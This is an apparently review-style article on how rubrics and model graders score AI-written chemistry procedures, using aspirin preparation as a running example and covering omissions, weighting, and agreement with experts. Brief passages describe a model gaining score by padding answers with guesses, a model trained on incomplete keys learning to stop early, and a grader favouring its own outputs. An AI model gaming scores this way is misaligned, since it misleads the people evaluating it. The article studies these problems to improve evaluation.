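*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting AI evaluations, includes sample instructions for a model grader. The instructions are for a hypothetical test on biology protocols and illustrate what a developer should disclose. The grader takes each step in the response, finds the most similar step in the "gold standard", and awards one point if the content and level of detail match, then adds up the points.

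The grader never has to list the key's steps that are missing from the response. D would earn nine points, one for each of its steps. It scores 100% if the developer divides by the number of steps in the response, and 90% if the developer divides by the number in the key. The sample instructions ask for the sum but don't specify a divisor. In a separate example about human graders, McCaslin and colleagues weight questions by the number of steps each one requires, which suggests dividing by the key's length. Even then, omitting this step lowers the score no more than omitting any other.

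The instructions also allow several steps in the response to match the same step in the key, so answer D could recover its lost point by filtering twice. Answer E would earn ten points, because its extra water doesn't change the score.

With the rubrics described earlier, the grader checks in the other direction, from key to response. A grader working through the required steps has to look for the water that D leaves out, but none of those steps would lead it to the water that E adds. It has to check in both directions to catch both faults. QFANG's training reward penalizes surplus steps, but most rubrics have no such penalty.

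### How much should one missing step cost?

If a ten-point rubric gave one point for each line of the short aspirin key, D would score 9. That would easily pass in *FrontierScience*, where seven points count as a success. *FrontierScience* asks for rubric items that are independent of each other, but the steps of a procedure depend on one another.

*The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) describes a simple test of such rubrics, called core-failure retention. The test is to pick an essential requirement and calculate how much of the score a response keeps if it fails only that requirement. For D, the result is 90%.

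The obvious remedy is to give essential steps more weight. The next table compares three ways of scoring the five answers. To score B fairly, the rubric accepts any suitable acid and any adequate heat. The unequal weights are 4 points for heating, 4 for destroying the anhydride and 0.25 for each of the other eight lines. Under the third rule, an answer fails if it gets either of the 4-point steps wrong.

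| Scoring | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 10 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 10 |
| Unequal weights | 10 | 9.75 | 6 | 6 | 10 |
| One critical failure fails the answer | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |

With a pass mark of seven, the unequal weights grade A to D correctly, but a response that omitted the salicylic acid would still score 9.75. An omission can fail an answer on its own only if the step is worth more than three points, and a ten-point rubric can include at most three such steps. The aspirin preparation has at least five steps whose omission should fail an answer: the two starting materials, the catalyst, the heat and the water that destroys the anhydride.

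Weights can't guarantee a sensible ranking either, as *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) shows in a short proof. Suppose the critical item carries 60% of the weight. System X fails it completely but does everything else perfectly, so it scores 0.4. System Y scores 0.3 on every item, including the critical one, so its total is 0.3 and it ranks below X. A similar example can be built for any weight below 100%. The paper concludes that a combined score can rank systems that already meet the safety requirement but can't establish that they meet it.

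There is also evidence that partial credit can be high when the result is wrong. *scBench-Long* (2026) grades AI agents' analyses of biological data with both a rubric and a fixed check of the final result. Of the 106 runs in the top tenth by rubric score, only 47 (44%) passed the final check, though this was well above the 11.7% pass rate for all runs.

**Critical-failure rules.** *KWBench* (2026), a benchmark of professional office work, sets the score to zero if a response fails any mandatory criterion. Otherwise

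score = 0.40 + 0.35 × g + 0.25 × i

where g is the share of "good-to-have" criteria the response meets and i is the share of "ideal" ones. Each mandatory criterion corresponds to a specific failure with a real consequence. This should make the criteria easier to agree on, because two chemists who prefer different aspirin procedures can still agree that nobody should filter a mixture containing 4 g of acetic anhydride.

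*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses a less strict version. It sets the total to zero if one essential criterion scores below half or if two are only partly met, but not if just one is partly met.

In chemistry, Li and colleagues have the question writers for LabOPBench record which omissions should lose many points and which errors or dangerous recommendations should score zero. Liu and colleagues used both approaches for QFANG. When they selected training procedures, they required an average score of at least 5 out of 10 across four categories, with no category below 3. But the model grader that scored QFANG's own procedures added up points from four categories, with up to 40 for the reaction, 30 for workup and purification, 20 for conditions, and 10 for safety and modern practice. D could lose every point for workup and safety and still score 60.

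Under a critical-failure rule, a single grading error can reduce a perfect response's score to zero. If a response has to meet five mandatory criteria and the grader wrongly fails each one 5% of the time, about 23% of perfect responses will score zero (1 − 0.95⁵). The rule also gives D the same score as a blank page, and B would score zero too if the question writer made phosphoric acid mandatory. Researchers could avoid this by reporting critical failures separately from the total.

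Answer E still passes a list of required steps, because it carries out all of them. The rubric also needs a failure clause, a condition that cancels the credit, such as "water enters the flask before the reaction is over". *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tested failure clauses, mainly on medical advice. The researchers edited answers to 300 clinical cases and measured how the score changed under three methods: a weighted sum, groups of criteria that must all hold, and such groups with failure clauses added.

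| Edit to the answer | Weighted sum | Groups | Groups with failure clauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name an extra item without analysing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Add a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Remove the most important advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |

Under the weighted sum, removing the most important advice changed the scores no more than a harmless paraphrase, which changed them by about one point. Failure clauses worked well against the harmful addition but helped less with the omission, possibly because many of the groups had already failed for other reasons.

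### Do model graders notice a missing step?

These rules help only if the grader notices that the step is missing. The best recent measurement of this comes from medicine. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) built 500 pairs of clinical notes, each consisting of a complete note and a copy with one error. The graders saw the transcript of the consultation and had to score the flawed note lower, so guessing would be right half the time.

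Eight grader designs were right 79–94% of the time when the error was an addition or alteration, but only 50–63% of the time when it was an omission. When the best design graded one note at a time, it flagged 8.3% of the notes with an omission and 6.5% of the perfect ones. Asking explicitly about completeness, rewording the prompt and taking several votes did not make the graders useful for finding omissions.

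Breaking the task into small questions did help. In one version, a model first listed the facts in the transcript, then checked whether each one was in the note. This caught 24.6% of the omissions and raised false alarms on 2.7% of perfect notes. A single long prompt that followed the same procedure caught 36.9% and raised false alarms on 6.2%. Both methods are far from reliable, and both failed when the missing fact was restated elsewhere in the note.

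A grader with an answer key should have an easier task, because the key already lists what to look for. For example, the grader can check whether the response destroys the excess anhydride before filtering. This is a good reason to prefer a rubric that grades each step separately over one overall grade. But D still washes the crystals with water, which a careless grader could mistake for the missing step.

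Language models can miss omissions even when they have the complete text. In *AbsenceBench* (2025), models compared an original document with an edited copy, much as a grader would compare the key with D. Fox and colleagues report that the models found insertions with F1 scores of 86–99.5%, but scored an average of 56.9% lower on deletions. One proposed explanation is that language models work by attending to pieces of text, and a gap contains none.

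*Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (Madiraju, 2026) tested whether four small open-weight models would accept worked mathematics solutions with a required step deleted. When asked whether the answer followed, the models passed 78–99% of these solutions. The largest model flagged 29.3% of solutions with an invented fact but only 4.7% of those with a deleted step. Madiraju notes that passing a solution with a deleted step is defensible if the reader can infer it. That defense is weaker for a procedure, because a chemist who follows D exactly will not add the water.

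These studies don't involve laboratory procedures, and the graders in the mathematics study were much weaker than today's best models. Liu and colleagues did test their grader on chemical procedures deliberately corrupted with a nonsensical reagent, two steps in the wrong order, or both. None had a step removed, so the test doesn't show whether the grader would catch the missing step in Answer D.

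### Steps that nobody writes down

Many omissions are harmless because a trained chemist would do the missing steps, often called tacit steps, without being told. The aspirin key, for example, leaves out clamping the flask, labeling it and wearing goggles. A response that left out "Dry" would probably cause no trouble either, since most chemists know that damp crystals give a false weight.

Whether an omission matters depends on what happens if the reader skips the step, and on whether the reader would do it without being told. An experienced chemist might notice that D leaves acetic anhydride in the flask and add water anyway, but a first-year student probably wouldn't, and a robot certainly wouldn't. The question should therefore specify the reader, as in "Write this for a student who has never done the preparation".

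Graders also need written rules for deciding which omissions are serious. When Fox and colleagues asked two language models to rate the importance of clinical details without such rules, the models' agreement was 0.18, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect. Agreement was 0.66 with a written rubric, but that test used a different pair of models and different details, so the rubric may not explain the whole improvement.

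McCaslin and colleagues' examples contain two standards for detail. The sample instructions for the model grader require about as much detail as the key has. Under the instructions for human graders, an answer doesn't get the point if a step is too vague to carry out. The standard for human graders is better for procedures because it doesn't depend on how much detail the key's writer included.

The opposite problem arises when the key leaves out steps. Suppose a patent's account of the aspirin preparation ends with "filtered to give the product". The key then has seven lines, and Answer A has ten, because it also includes washing, recrystallising and drying the crystals. Answer A's recall is 100%, but it gets no credit for the extra steps, and its precision falls to 70%. A model trained to match such keys would learn to stop after filtration, which would raise its score but make its procedures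 worse.

### Listing every possible fault

In answers to fault-finding questions, the added material can be extra guesses. Suppose a flask contains mostly unreacted salicylic acid, and there are ten equally likely causes. A model that names one cause has a 10% chance of matching the key. If it names five, the chance rises to 50%, although its diagnosis is no better. Any grader that only checks whether the key appears in the response will reward this over-answering.

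ProtocolQA2, the fault-finding part of LABBench2, has 125 questions about biology protocols. Each protocol has one planted error. Because models tend to suggest several changes, Laurent and colleagues end the prompt with a line asking for just one important error. In chemistry, Li and colleagues grade only the first real answer, and they support this rule with a similar instruction to give only the main cause and its best solution.

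Another approach is to let the model add what it likes but penalise it for mistakes. The grader instructions in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025), written for short factual questions, allow a response to hedge if it includes the full correct answer and nothing incorrect. Under this rule, a list of five causes would fail because four are wrong, but a correct diagnosis with one mistaken remark about the colour of the crystals would also fail.

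Asking for one answer is fair if the question has only one. When the evidence is ambiguous, a chemist would often prefer two or three likely causes and a quick test to tell them apart. A benchmark that requires a single answer doesn't measure whether a model can provide these.

### Should true additions score zero?

*ChemInsight* has an unusually strict rule against added material. Its model grader gives full credit only if the response covers all the key concepts and adds nothing extraneous. A response that omits or misexplains one major point can earn up to half credit. A response that introduces concepts found in neither the question nor the reference answer gets zero, "even if they are chemically true". If the grader is unsure whether to give partial credit or none, it gives zero if the response includes an unrequested mechanism or term.

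Such a rule is reasonable because the benchmark's written explanations usually involve only one or two central ideas, and a model that is guessing can include them among many related terms. Some questions also come with keywords, and the grader gives more credit for covering more of them, which would encourage padding if additions were not penalized. The rule also means the grader doesn't have to judge whether each additional claim is true, which it may do badly.

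But the rule treats a correct second explanation like an invented one. It also penalizes adding something true more than leaving something out. *ChemInsight* acknowledges that its graders may misjudge correct reasoning that differs from the reference answer. Its question writers can override the general rules with a special note, so grading is stricter on some questions than on others. One sample question gives full credit for any single keyword.

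The rule was not written for whole procedures and would give bad results if applied to them. Answer A would score zero if it ended with a ferric chloride test for leftover salicylic acid that the key didn't mention. B would score zero for its sodium bicarbonate. D could earn half marks, because it adds nothing and leaves out one major point.

Li and colleagues' rule would suit procedures better, because it ignores later material that neither changes the answer nor introduces a danger. Under it, answer A would lose no credit for the ferric chloride test. To cover answer E, the rule would need another condition for additions that ruin the reaction without making it dangerous. Neither the test nor the extra water appears in the key, so the grader would have to know enough chemistry to tell which one ruins the reaction.

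## How closely do automated grades agree with expert chemists?

To test whether a model grader has enough chemistry knowledge, researchers usually have chemists grade some of the same answers and measure how closely the two sets of grades agree. There are several measures of agreement, and the same grader can score well on one and poorly on another.

### Four measures of agreement

Suppose an expert and a model grader each pass or fail the same 100 answers.

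| | Expert passes | Expert fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader passes | 70 | 15 | 85 |
| Grader fails | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| Total | 75 | 25 | 100 |

If the expert is always right, the grader has wrongly passed 15 answers and wrongly failed 5.

Percentage agreement is the share of answers that get the same grade from the automated grader and the expert, here 80%. A grader that passed every answer would already agree with the expert 75% of the time. The automated grader also caught only 10 of the 25 bad answers.

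Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement that would happen by chance. The grader passes 85% of the answers and the expert passes 75%. If their grades were unrelated, both would pass 63.75% of the answers (0.85 × 0.75) and both would fail 3.75% (0.15 × 0.25), so the expected agreement is 67.5%.

kappa = (observed − expected) ÷ (1 − expected) = (0.80 − 0.675) ÷ (1 − 0.675) = 0.38

Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1 and chance agreement gives 0, which is also what the grader that passes everything would get.

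Average bias is the grader's average score minus the expert's. Here the grader passed 85% of answers and the expert passed 75%, so the bias is +10 percentage points. If the grader had wrongly passed 10 answers and wrongly failed 10 others, its bias would be zero even though it had misgraded 20 answers.

For scores on a scale, researchers often use the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC). This is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the answers:

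ICC = variance between answers ÷ (variance between answers + variance between graders + remaining variance)

Suppose an expert gives three answers 3, 4 and 5 points, and a model grader gives them 2, 3 and 4. The grader ranks the answers in the same order as the expert but scores each one point lower. The variance between answers is 1, the variance between graders is 0.5 and there is no residual variance, so the ICC is 1 ÷ 1.5, or 0.67. Another version of the ICC leaves out the variance between graders and would be 1 here. The version that includes it is better when a score has a fixed meaning. With a pass mark of 4, for example, the expert passes two of these answers and the grader only one.

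### Do graders notice planted errors?

Researchers can also test a grader without chemists by planting errors in correct procedures. Liu and colleagues did this with GPT-5, which graded QFANG's procedures out of 100. They altered the patents' own procedures and had GPT-5 compare each altered version with the original.

| Change to the procedure | Average score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Harmless rewording, such as "MeOH" for methanol | 90.5 |
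| A key reagent replaced with a nonsensical one | 39.1 |
| Two important steps swapped | 39.7 |
| Both errors | 26.8 |

The grader clearly separates the reworded procedures from the corrupted ones. QFANG's procedures averaged 78.2 on the same scale, and GPT-5's, written with three examples to follow, averaged 67.8. The grader also deducts points for departing from QFANG's machine-readable format, which may explain part of that gap.

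But these are gross errors. A nonsensical reagent would be wrong in almost any procedure, so a grader might notice it without the key. Answer C's "80 °F" is an ordinary temperature, and the only clue that it is wrong here is the letter F. Even if the grader noticed and deducted all 20 points for conditions, C would still score 80, slightly above QFANG's average. It would score lower only if the grader also worked out that the reaction would barely start.

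The averages also don't show how many corrupted procedures received high scores. An average of 39.1 could mean that every procedure scored about 39, or that a quarter of them scored 90 and the rest about 22, in which case the grader would have missed one error in four.

The best evidence on subtler errors comes from biology. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *LabCompiler*, planted one plausible error in each of 2,000 protocols, such as an incubation at 4 °C instead of 37 °C. They asked models to classify each error as one of four types and repair it, and two other models graded the repairs.

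| Planted error | GPT-5.6 Sol: type identified | GPT-5.6 Sol: repair score | Claude Opus 5: type identified | Claude Opus 5: repair score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong parameter or reagent | 72.6% | 52.6 | 79.4% | 61.2 |
| Critical step deleted | 79.6% | 39.0 | 78.4% | 38.9 |
| Two distant steps inconsistent | 48.4% | 55.3 | 54.4% | 56.2 |
| Exact instruction made vague | 48.2% | 26.8 | 47.4% | 25.3 |

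Random guessing would identify the type 25% of the time, and a perfect repair score is 100. Both models usually recognised that a step was missing but often failed to restore it properly.

These models had to repair protocols, which is harder than grading them with the original protocol as a key, because a grader could compare the two texts line by line. Still, the results show that strong models can overlook or misdiagnose an error that looks plausible in context. Notes on past mistakes seem to help. The researchers' own system identified 66.9% of the error types on average, and 77.6% after building up troubleshooting notes from 400 practice protocols.

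A similar test for chemistry graders could plant errors of different sizes. Researchers could change the aspirin bath from 80 °C to 75, 60, 40 or 27 °C and record the temperature at which the grader starts rejecting the answer. A chemist would need to decide which changes matter, since rejecting 75 °C would also be a mistake.

### Grades for single answers

The most detailed comparison of automated and expert grades for synthesis procedures comes from materials science. In *LeMat-Synth*, Lederbauer, Betala and colleagues (2025) had language models extract procedures from published papers into a structured format. Eleven experts with master's or doctoral training scored 80 procedures from 36 papers on seven criteria, each from 1 to 5. Four models then graded the extractions on the same criteria. The table leaves out models' grades of their own extractions.

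| Grader | ICC | Kappa | Rank correlation | Average bias (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.28 | 0.19 | 0.41 | −0.30 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.20 | −0.45 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.18 | −0.13 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.07 | −0.04 | 0.34 | +0.57 |

None of the graders agreed well with the experts on individual procedures. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best, but each result is based on only about 20 papers, and the standard error of its ICC is 0.15. The ranking of the graders is therefore uncertain.

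Gemini 3 Flash's results show why more than one measure is useful. Its rank correlation is the second highest, so it was fairly good at telling better extractions from worse ones, but it scored them more than half a point too high on average. Leniency explains only part of the disagreement, because the version of the ICC that ignores constant differences is still only 0.12.

Some of the disagreement was about how many points to deduct for an error. One paper described growing a crystal by the floating-zone technique, but the extraction called it "flux growth", which is a different method. The four graders gave this extraction between 2.5 and 4.9 points. Gemini 3 Flash, which had made the extraction, missed the mistake and gave the 4.9. The human score was 4.5, perhaps because six of the seven criteria had little to do with the name of the method.

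The graders also disagreed about correct extractions, giving one of them scores from 2.9 to 5.0. DeepSeek-V3.2 gave the lowest score because the extraction lacked amounts and equipment that the paper didn't specify. A grader like this would also mark down a response for leaving out details that aren't in the key.

Lederbauer and colleagues chose DeepSeek-V3.2 to grade their full collection because Claude Sonnet 4.6 would have cost too much. They first selected high-quality procedures by requiring a score above 4, but this let through a group of extractions with one step or none that the grader had rated highly. They then also required more than one step, which can be checked without any knowledge of chemistry.

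Agreement was better on an ordinary chemistry exam. *Assisting the Grading of a Handwritten General Chemistry Exam with Artificial Intelligence* (Cvengros and Kortemeyer, 2025) compared grades from OpenAI's o4-mini with those from teaching assistants at ETH Zurich. The model received a scan of each page of a student's exam and the matching page of the rubric. It graded 13,616 answers from 296 students to 46 question parts worth 60 points in total.

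The model gave exactly the same number of points as the teaching assistant 64% of the time. The rate varied by type of question:

| Type of question | Exactly the same points |
|---|---|
| Long explanation | 80% |
| Short answer | 74% |
| Multiple choice | 69% |
| Reaction equation | 66% |
| Calculation | 65% |
| Drawing a structure | 56% |
| Drawing on a graph | 33% |

These rates are not strictly comparable, because some types of question had more possible scores than others. Exact agreement is also hard to reach when an answer can earn quarter points, and the average difference was only 0.21 points. But the low rates for drawings and graphs are a reason for caution with benchmarks that include images. In one case, the model mistook the energy axis of a diagram for an electron and gave a correct answer no credit.

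None of the exam questions asked for a laboratory procedure, and most had answers much shorter than a procedure. The results are probably more relevant to questions about a single quantity or condition than to questions asking for a whole preparation.

### How poor grades can give a good ranking

Benchmarks mainly use total scores to compare models, and a total can be accurate even when many of the grades behind it are wrong. On the six problems of the ETH exam, the model's scores accounted for 61% to 85% of the variation in the teaching assistants' scores, compared with 91% for the exam as a whole. Some answers received too many points and others too few, and these errors partly cancelled out in the total.

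The size of this effect is easy to estimate. Suppose a grader wrongly passes 10% of a model's answers and wrongly fails another 10%, at random. On a benchmark of N questions, the typical error in the model's total score is

√(0.2 ÷ N)

This comes to 4.5 percentage points for 100 questions and 1.4 for 1,000. With 1,000 questions, such a grader could misgrade one answer in five and still reliably rank two models whose scores were ten points apart.

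Grading errors average out only if they are random, and rankings stay fair only if the errors affect every model equally. In ChemActor, Zhang and colleagues had six chemistry graduate students score action sequences that four models produced from written procedures. Four language models also graded these sequences, comparing and debating their scores over several rounds before giving final grades.

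| Model being graded | Average of the four graders | Students |
|---|---|---|
| ChemActor (trained without generated data) | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| T5-ChemTrans | 0.78 | 0.58 |
| Mistral | 0.76 | 0.61 |
| T5-Base | 0.71 | 0.50 |

The graders and the students ranked the same models best and worst, but the students placed Mistral above T5-ChemTrans and every grader did the reverse. Zhang and colleagues still describe the two rankings as consistent. The graders scored T5-ChemTrans about 0.20 higher than the students did, and Mistral about 0.15 higher. That 0.05 difference reversed Mistral's 0.03 lead in the students' scores.

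The graders also found almost no difference between ChemActor and T5-ChemTrans, while the students found a clear one. The four graders' agreement is weak evidence that they were right, because they discussed their scores before settling on them.

A bigger reversal occurred in an early study of a chemistry agent, *Augmenting large language models with chemistry tools* (Bran, Cox and colleagues, 2024). The agent, ChemCrow, gives GPT-4 access to specialist chemistry software. Chemists preferred ChemCrow's answers to those of GPT-4 alone, but a GPT-4 grader had the opposite preference. Today's graders are far better at chemistry than GPT-4 was, so this result is mainly of historical interest.

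In the materials study, all four graders agreed with the experts that Claude Sonnet 4.6 made the best extractions, despite their poor agreement on individual procedures. Their rankings of the other three models matched the experts' less closely. The experts ranked Gemini 3 Flash second, but three of the graders ranked it last.

Gemini 3 Flash's ranking of the models came closest to the experts', even though it had the lowest ICC. With only four models to rank, moving one by a place or two changes the result a lot, so this close match is weak evidence for choosing a grader. Gemini 3 Flash also favoured its own extractions, giving them 4.80 on average and the other models' 3.52, and only part of this gap reflected a real difference in quality.

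Similar average scores can be just as misleading. In the LabCompiler study, eight biologists checked 30% of the graded responses. Two of them independently scored each response without knowing which model had written it or what score the model graders had given it. For each task, the experts' average score was within 2 percentage points of the model graders' average.

This careful design provides good evidence that the graders were neither too strict nor too lenient overall. But Li and colleagues report only the difference between averages, which can be small even when many individual grades are wrong. To show that individual grades are reliable, researchers would also have to publish kappa, the ICC, or a table showing how many grades were too strict and how many were too lenient.

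### Does a more elaborate grader do better?

One might expect a grader to agree better with experts if it considered each criterion separately. Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, tested this at the research organisation RAND. They used four sets of expert-graded responses, two of them in biology and the others covering student essays and attempts to get around a model's safeguards. They compared five methods:

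- **Single rubric:** the grader receives the whole rubric in one prompt and gives one score.
- **List of items:** the grader works through an itemised list of criteria.
- **Criteria decomposition:** the rubric is split into a tree of narrower criteria.
- **Metaprompting:** a language model first rewrites the rubric.
- **Prompt optimisation:** a program called DSPy adjusts the prompt automatically using examples.

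The single rubric worked best, reducing the average difference from the experts' scores by 9 to 25 percentage points compared with the researchers' initial basic graders. Splitting the criteria did consistently worse than the simpler methods. Rewriting the rubric and optimising the prompt also did poorly, often because the resulting rubrics and prompts suited the artificial examples used to develop them better than the real responses. The list of items had no consistent advantage, though it may help small models or tasks with many criteria.

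This does not necessarily contradict the finding by Fox and colleagues that small, separate questions helped graders notice omissions in clinical notes, because the two studies measured different things. Dev and colleagues measured how close the overall score was to an expert's, and an expert's overall impression may not be the sum of many small judgements. Fox and colleagues measured whether the grader found one particular error. A grader could give D a reasonable overall score and still miss that it never destroys the acetic anhydride.

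For a chemistry benchmark, it is sensible to try both methods on a sample of answers that chemists have graded. A single rubric is the better starting point because it is cheaper and fewer things can go wrong. Separate questions may be worth adding for the few steps that can ruin the preparation or make it dangerous.

The best single-rubric grader was also about as accurate as a small group of non-experts, and sometimes more accurate, at less than a thousandth of the cost. That is a good reason not to hire non-experts for this kind of grading, but it doesn't show that the grader can replace a chemist. Dev and colleagues recommend checking graders against experts before using them.

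### What exactly did the experts judge?

An expert can grade a response by applying the key or by judging whether the procedure would work. Two careful chemists can reach different results on the same response if they use different methods.

Suppose one chemist checks the five aspirin answers against the key's list of steps, while the other decides which answers would safely produce aspirin if followed.

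| Answer | Chemist applying the key | Chemist judging the procedure |
|---|---|---|
| A | Pass | Pass |
| B | Fail | Pass |
| C | Fail | Fail |
| D | Fail | Fail |
| E | Pass | Fail |

The two chemists disagree about answer B, which uses a different acid, and answer E, which includes every step in the key but adds water too early. A model grader that agreed perfectly with the first chemist would therefore disagree with the second on two of the five answers.

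Most of the comparisons above mainly test how well a grader applies a key. Lederbauer and colleagues asked their experts whether an extraction matched the paper, and they state that this doesn't show whether the paper's procedure is correct. The biologists in the LabCompiler study used the same rubrics as the model graders. High agreement in such studies shows that a grader can apply a key as an expert would, but it doesn't test the key.

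The teaching assistants at ETH worked from a detailed rubric but often gave partial credit for a sensible attempt. If a student made a mistake in one part and used the wrong value correctly in the next, they usually gave full credit for the later part. They also kept a log of valid solutions that the rubric hadn't foreseen, so that later students with the same idea would get the same points. The model had only the rubric page, so some of its disagreements with the assistants may reflect missing instructions rather than poor judgement.

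The clearest example of the second job is the blind review for Vaucher and colleagues, in which a chemist found most of the model's procedures adequate, although very few matched the patent exactly. Validating a grader only against people applying the key would not have revealed this gap between adequacy and exact match.

### How far do experts agree with each other?

A grader's agreement with an expert means little unless we know how well two experts agree with each other. Suppose two equally reliable chemists make independent errors and their scores correlate at 0.5. Even a grader that measured the true quality of every answer perfectly would correlate with each chemist at only about 0.71, the square root of 0.5. A grader that correlated with each chemist at 0.6 would look mediocre, even though that is higher than the correlation between the two chemists.

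Unfortunately, the studies with the most relevant material don't report this figure:

- In *LeMat-Synth*, the experts discussed ambiguous cases and agreed on an answer.
- In ChemActor, each student scored a different part of the test set.
- On the ETH exam, one teaching assistant graded each question part for all students.
- In LabCompiler, two experts scored each response, but the published results combine their scores.

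At ETH, the instructor and the assistant graded about the first twenty answers to each question together and discussed unusual cases. This makes grading more consistent, but it also means there is no second, independent set of grades. Cvengros and Kortemeyer explain that collecting one would have meant giving up these safeguards.

Human markers agreed closely in the physics study by Yeadon and colleagues but poorly in the study of law essays. Agreement on chemistry procedures probably falls between the two. Chemists should agree that 27 °C is too cold for the aspirin reaction, but they may differ on how many points to deduct for a missing recrystallisation. The ICC of 0.28 in the materials study is therefore hard to interpret, because it could reflect a weak grader, inconsistent experts or both.

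Experts also make mistakes. On one exam question, students had to identify what mercury-203 decays into, which is thallium-203 (²⁰³Tl). One student appears to have written ²⁰³Ti, which would be titanium. The model marked this wrong, but the teaching assistant gave full credit, probably after misreading the handwriting. The researchers treated the assistants' grades as correct, so they counted the model's grade as an error even if it was right.

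Appeals correct only some of these mistakes. About a third of the students reviewed how their exams were graded and found fewer than five errors. But students seldom complain about points they didn't deserve, so appeals would mostly have revealed wrongly failed answers and missed wrongly passed ones, whether a person or a model had graded them.

A chemist reading a benchmark response may likewise easily misread "80 °F" as "80 °C" if the procedure looks familiar and most of it is right. It therefore makes sense to run the software checks on units before a chemist sees the answer.

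### Which answers should go to a chemist?

Having people read every answer is expensive. At ETH, 16 teaching assistants spent about five hours each grading the exam. For the 296 students in the study, grading by assistants would cost about $2,250, compared with $100 for the model. For LabCompiler, reviewers with doctorates received $5 for each planted error they checked. Reviewing all 6,048 LabOPBench responses once at that price would cost about $30,000. At the rate ETH pays its teaching assistants, $5 pays for about seven minutes, which is enough to compare a response with a key but perhaps not to think through a whole preparation.

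Researchers can save money by using a model to grade most answers and sending only the doubtful ones to an expert, but it is difficult to decide which answers are doubtful.

Cvengros and Kortemeyer expected the model to mark correct answers wrong more often than it marked wrong answers correct, so they tried accepting its grade only when the score was high enough. A person would grade the rest.

| Lowest score accepted | Answers accepted | Model's score too low by more than 0.25 points | Model's score too high |
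|---|---|---|---|
| No minimum | 100% | 15% | 14% |
| Half the available points | 47% | 6% | 25% |
| 70% of the points | 33% | 1% | 23% |
| Full points | 27% | 0% | 20% |

The last two columns are shares of the accepted answers. Under the rule, almost no students lose points unfairly. But even among the answers that got full points from the model, one in five had received less from the teaching assistants.

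This is a reasonable trade in an exam, but a poor one for laboratory procedures, where a wrongly passed answer can be dangerous. On the ten-point aspirin rubric used earlier, B scored 7 and C and D scored 8. A rule that accepted any score above half the points would pass all three, and no chemist would see C or D. Accepting only full scores would send all three to a chemist, but E would still pass because it includes every step on the list.

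**Surprising scores.** The same researchers also looked for grades that didn't fit the rest of a student's results. They estimated each student's ability, θ, along with the difficulty of each question, b, and how sharply the question separates strong students from weak ones, a. The expected share of the points is then

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

The model's grade was accepted if it was within 0.5 of this expected share. Grades for 85% of the answers met this criterion, but exact agreement stayed at 64%.

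On benchmarks, the better a model is in general, the less likely this method is to catch its rare bad answers. If a = 1 and a strong model's ability is 2 above the question's difficulty, the expected share is 0.88. Full credit is only 0.12 higher, so the method accepts it whether or not the answer deserves it.

**Disputed scores.** Another option is to use two graders and send an answer to a chemist when the graders disagree. Suppose both have the error rates in the first table of this section, so each wrongly passes 15 of the 25 bad answers and wrongly fails 5 of the 75 good ones. If their mistakes are independent, they will disagree on about 21 of the 100 answers. A chemist who grades those correctly will reduce the errors from 20 to about 9.

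That would be a good result for reading a fifth of the answers, but two graders with the same key are unlikely to make independent mistakes. Both may fail B, for example, and then the chemist won't see it. If they make exactly the same mistakes, they never disagree and all 20 errors remain.

Running one grader several times has the same limitation. Cvengros and Kortemeyer ran theirs five times. The ICC between single runs was 0.84 for individual question parts, and they estimate that averaging five runs would raise it to 0.96. Averaging makes the grades more repeatable, but it doesn't correct errors that the grader repeats on every run, such as misreading a question.

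**Random checks.** These rules will all miss an error that looks normal to every grader, so a chemist also has to read a random sample of the unflagged answers. If the grader wrongly passed 15% of them, a sample of 100 will usually estimate that rate to within about 7 percentage points, and a sample of 400 to within about 3.5. The chemist should decide whether each procedure would work before seeing the key or the model's grade. Otherwise the check may only confirm that the grader followed the key.

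## How reliable is the key itself, and does matching it predict success in the laboratory?

When chemists judge procedures without the key, some of their disagreements with the grader will turn out to be mistakes in the key. Such mistakes affect a model's score as follows:

score = (1 − e) × a + e × m

Here e is the share of keys that are wrong, a is the share of correctly keyed questions that the model answers correctly, and m is the share of wrongly keyed questions on which the model gives the key's wrong answer.

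If 10% of the keys are wrong, a chemist who answers every question correctly scores 90%. A model that correctly answers 95% of the questions with correct keys scores 85.5% if it matches none of the wrong keys, and 90.5% if it matches half of them. A model that learned from the same flawed sources as the key can therefore outscore the chemist.

### How errors get into a key

Some errors are already in the source. Patents often give inconsistent amounts, according to Liu and colleagues, and companies write them more to protect inventions than to help others repeat the work.

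One patent procedure in QFANG's training data joins an alcohol to an isocyanate. It uses 1.36 mmol of isocyanate for 0.27 mmol of alcohol, or five equivalents, although slightly more than one is normally enough. The yield was 4%. Liu and colleagues explain that the leftover isocyanate reacts with water during the workup and forms by-products that are hard to remove. When they gave QFANG the same reaction, it proposed using about 1.1 equivalents and adding a catalyst.

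If this patent were the key, a response that copied its procedure would get full marks even though the procedure gave a 4% yield, while QFANG's response would lose credit for its amounts, solvent and catalyst. However, the case for QFANG's version rests on chemical reasoning rather than an experiment. The patent's chemists warmed the mixture overnight, so they may have used extra isocyanate because the reaction was slow.

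Other errors appear when a program converts the source into steps. If an aspirin procedure says "the acid was added dropwise", the program must work out that "the acid" is phosphoric acid, a liquid, and not salicylic acid, a solid. Liu and colleagues have GPT-4o replace every such mention with a code name for the substance. They then rebuild the paragraph and discard it if it differs too much from the original. This catches missing or garbled text, but one wrong code name could go undetected because it changes few characters. Finally, GPT-4o also checks the steps against the paragraph, so it may repeat its own misreading.

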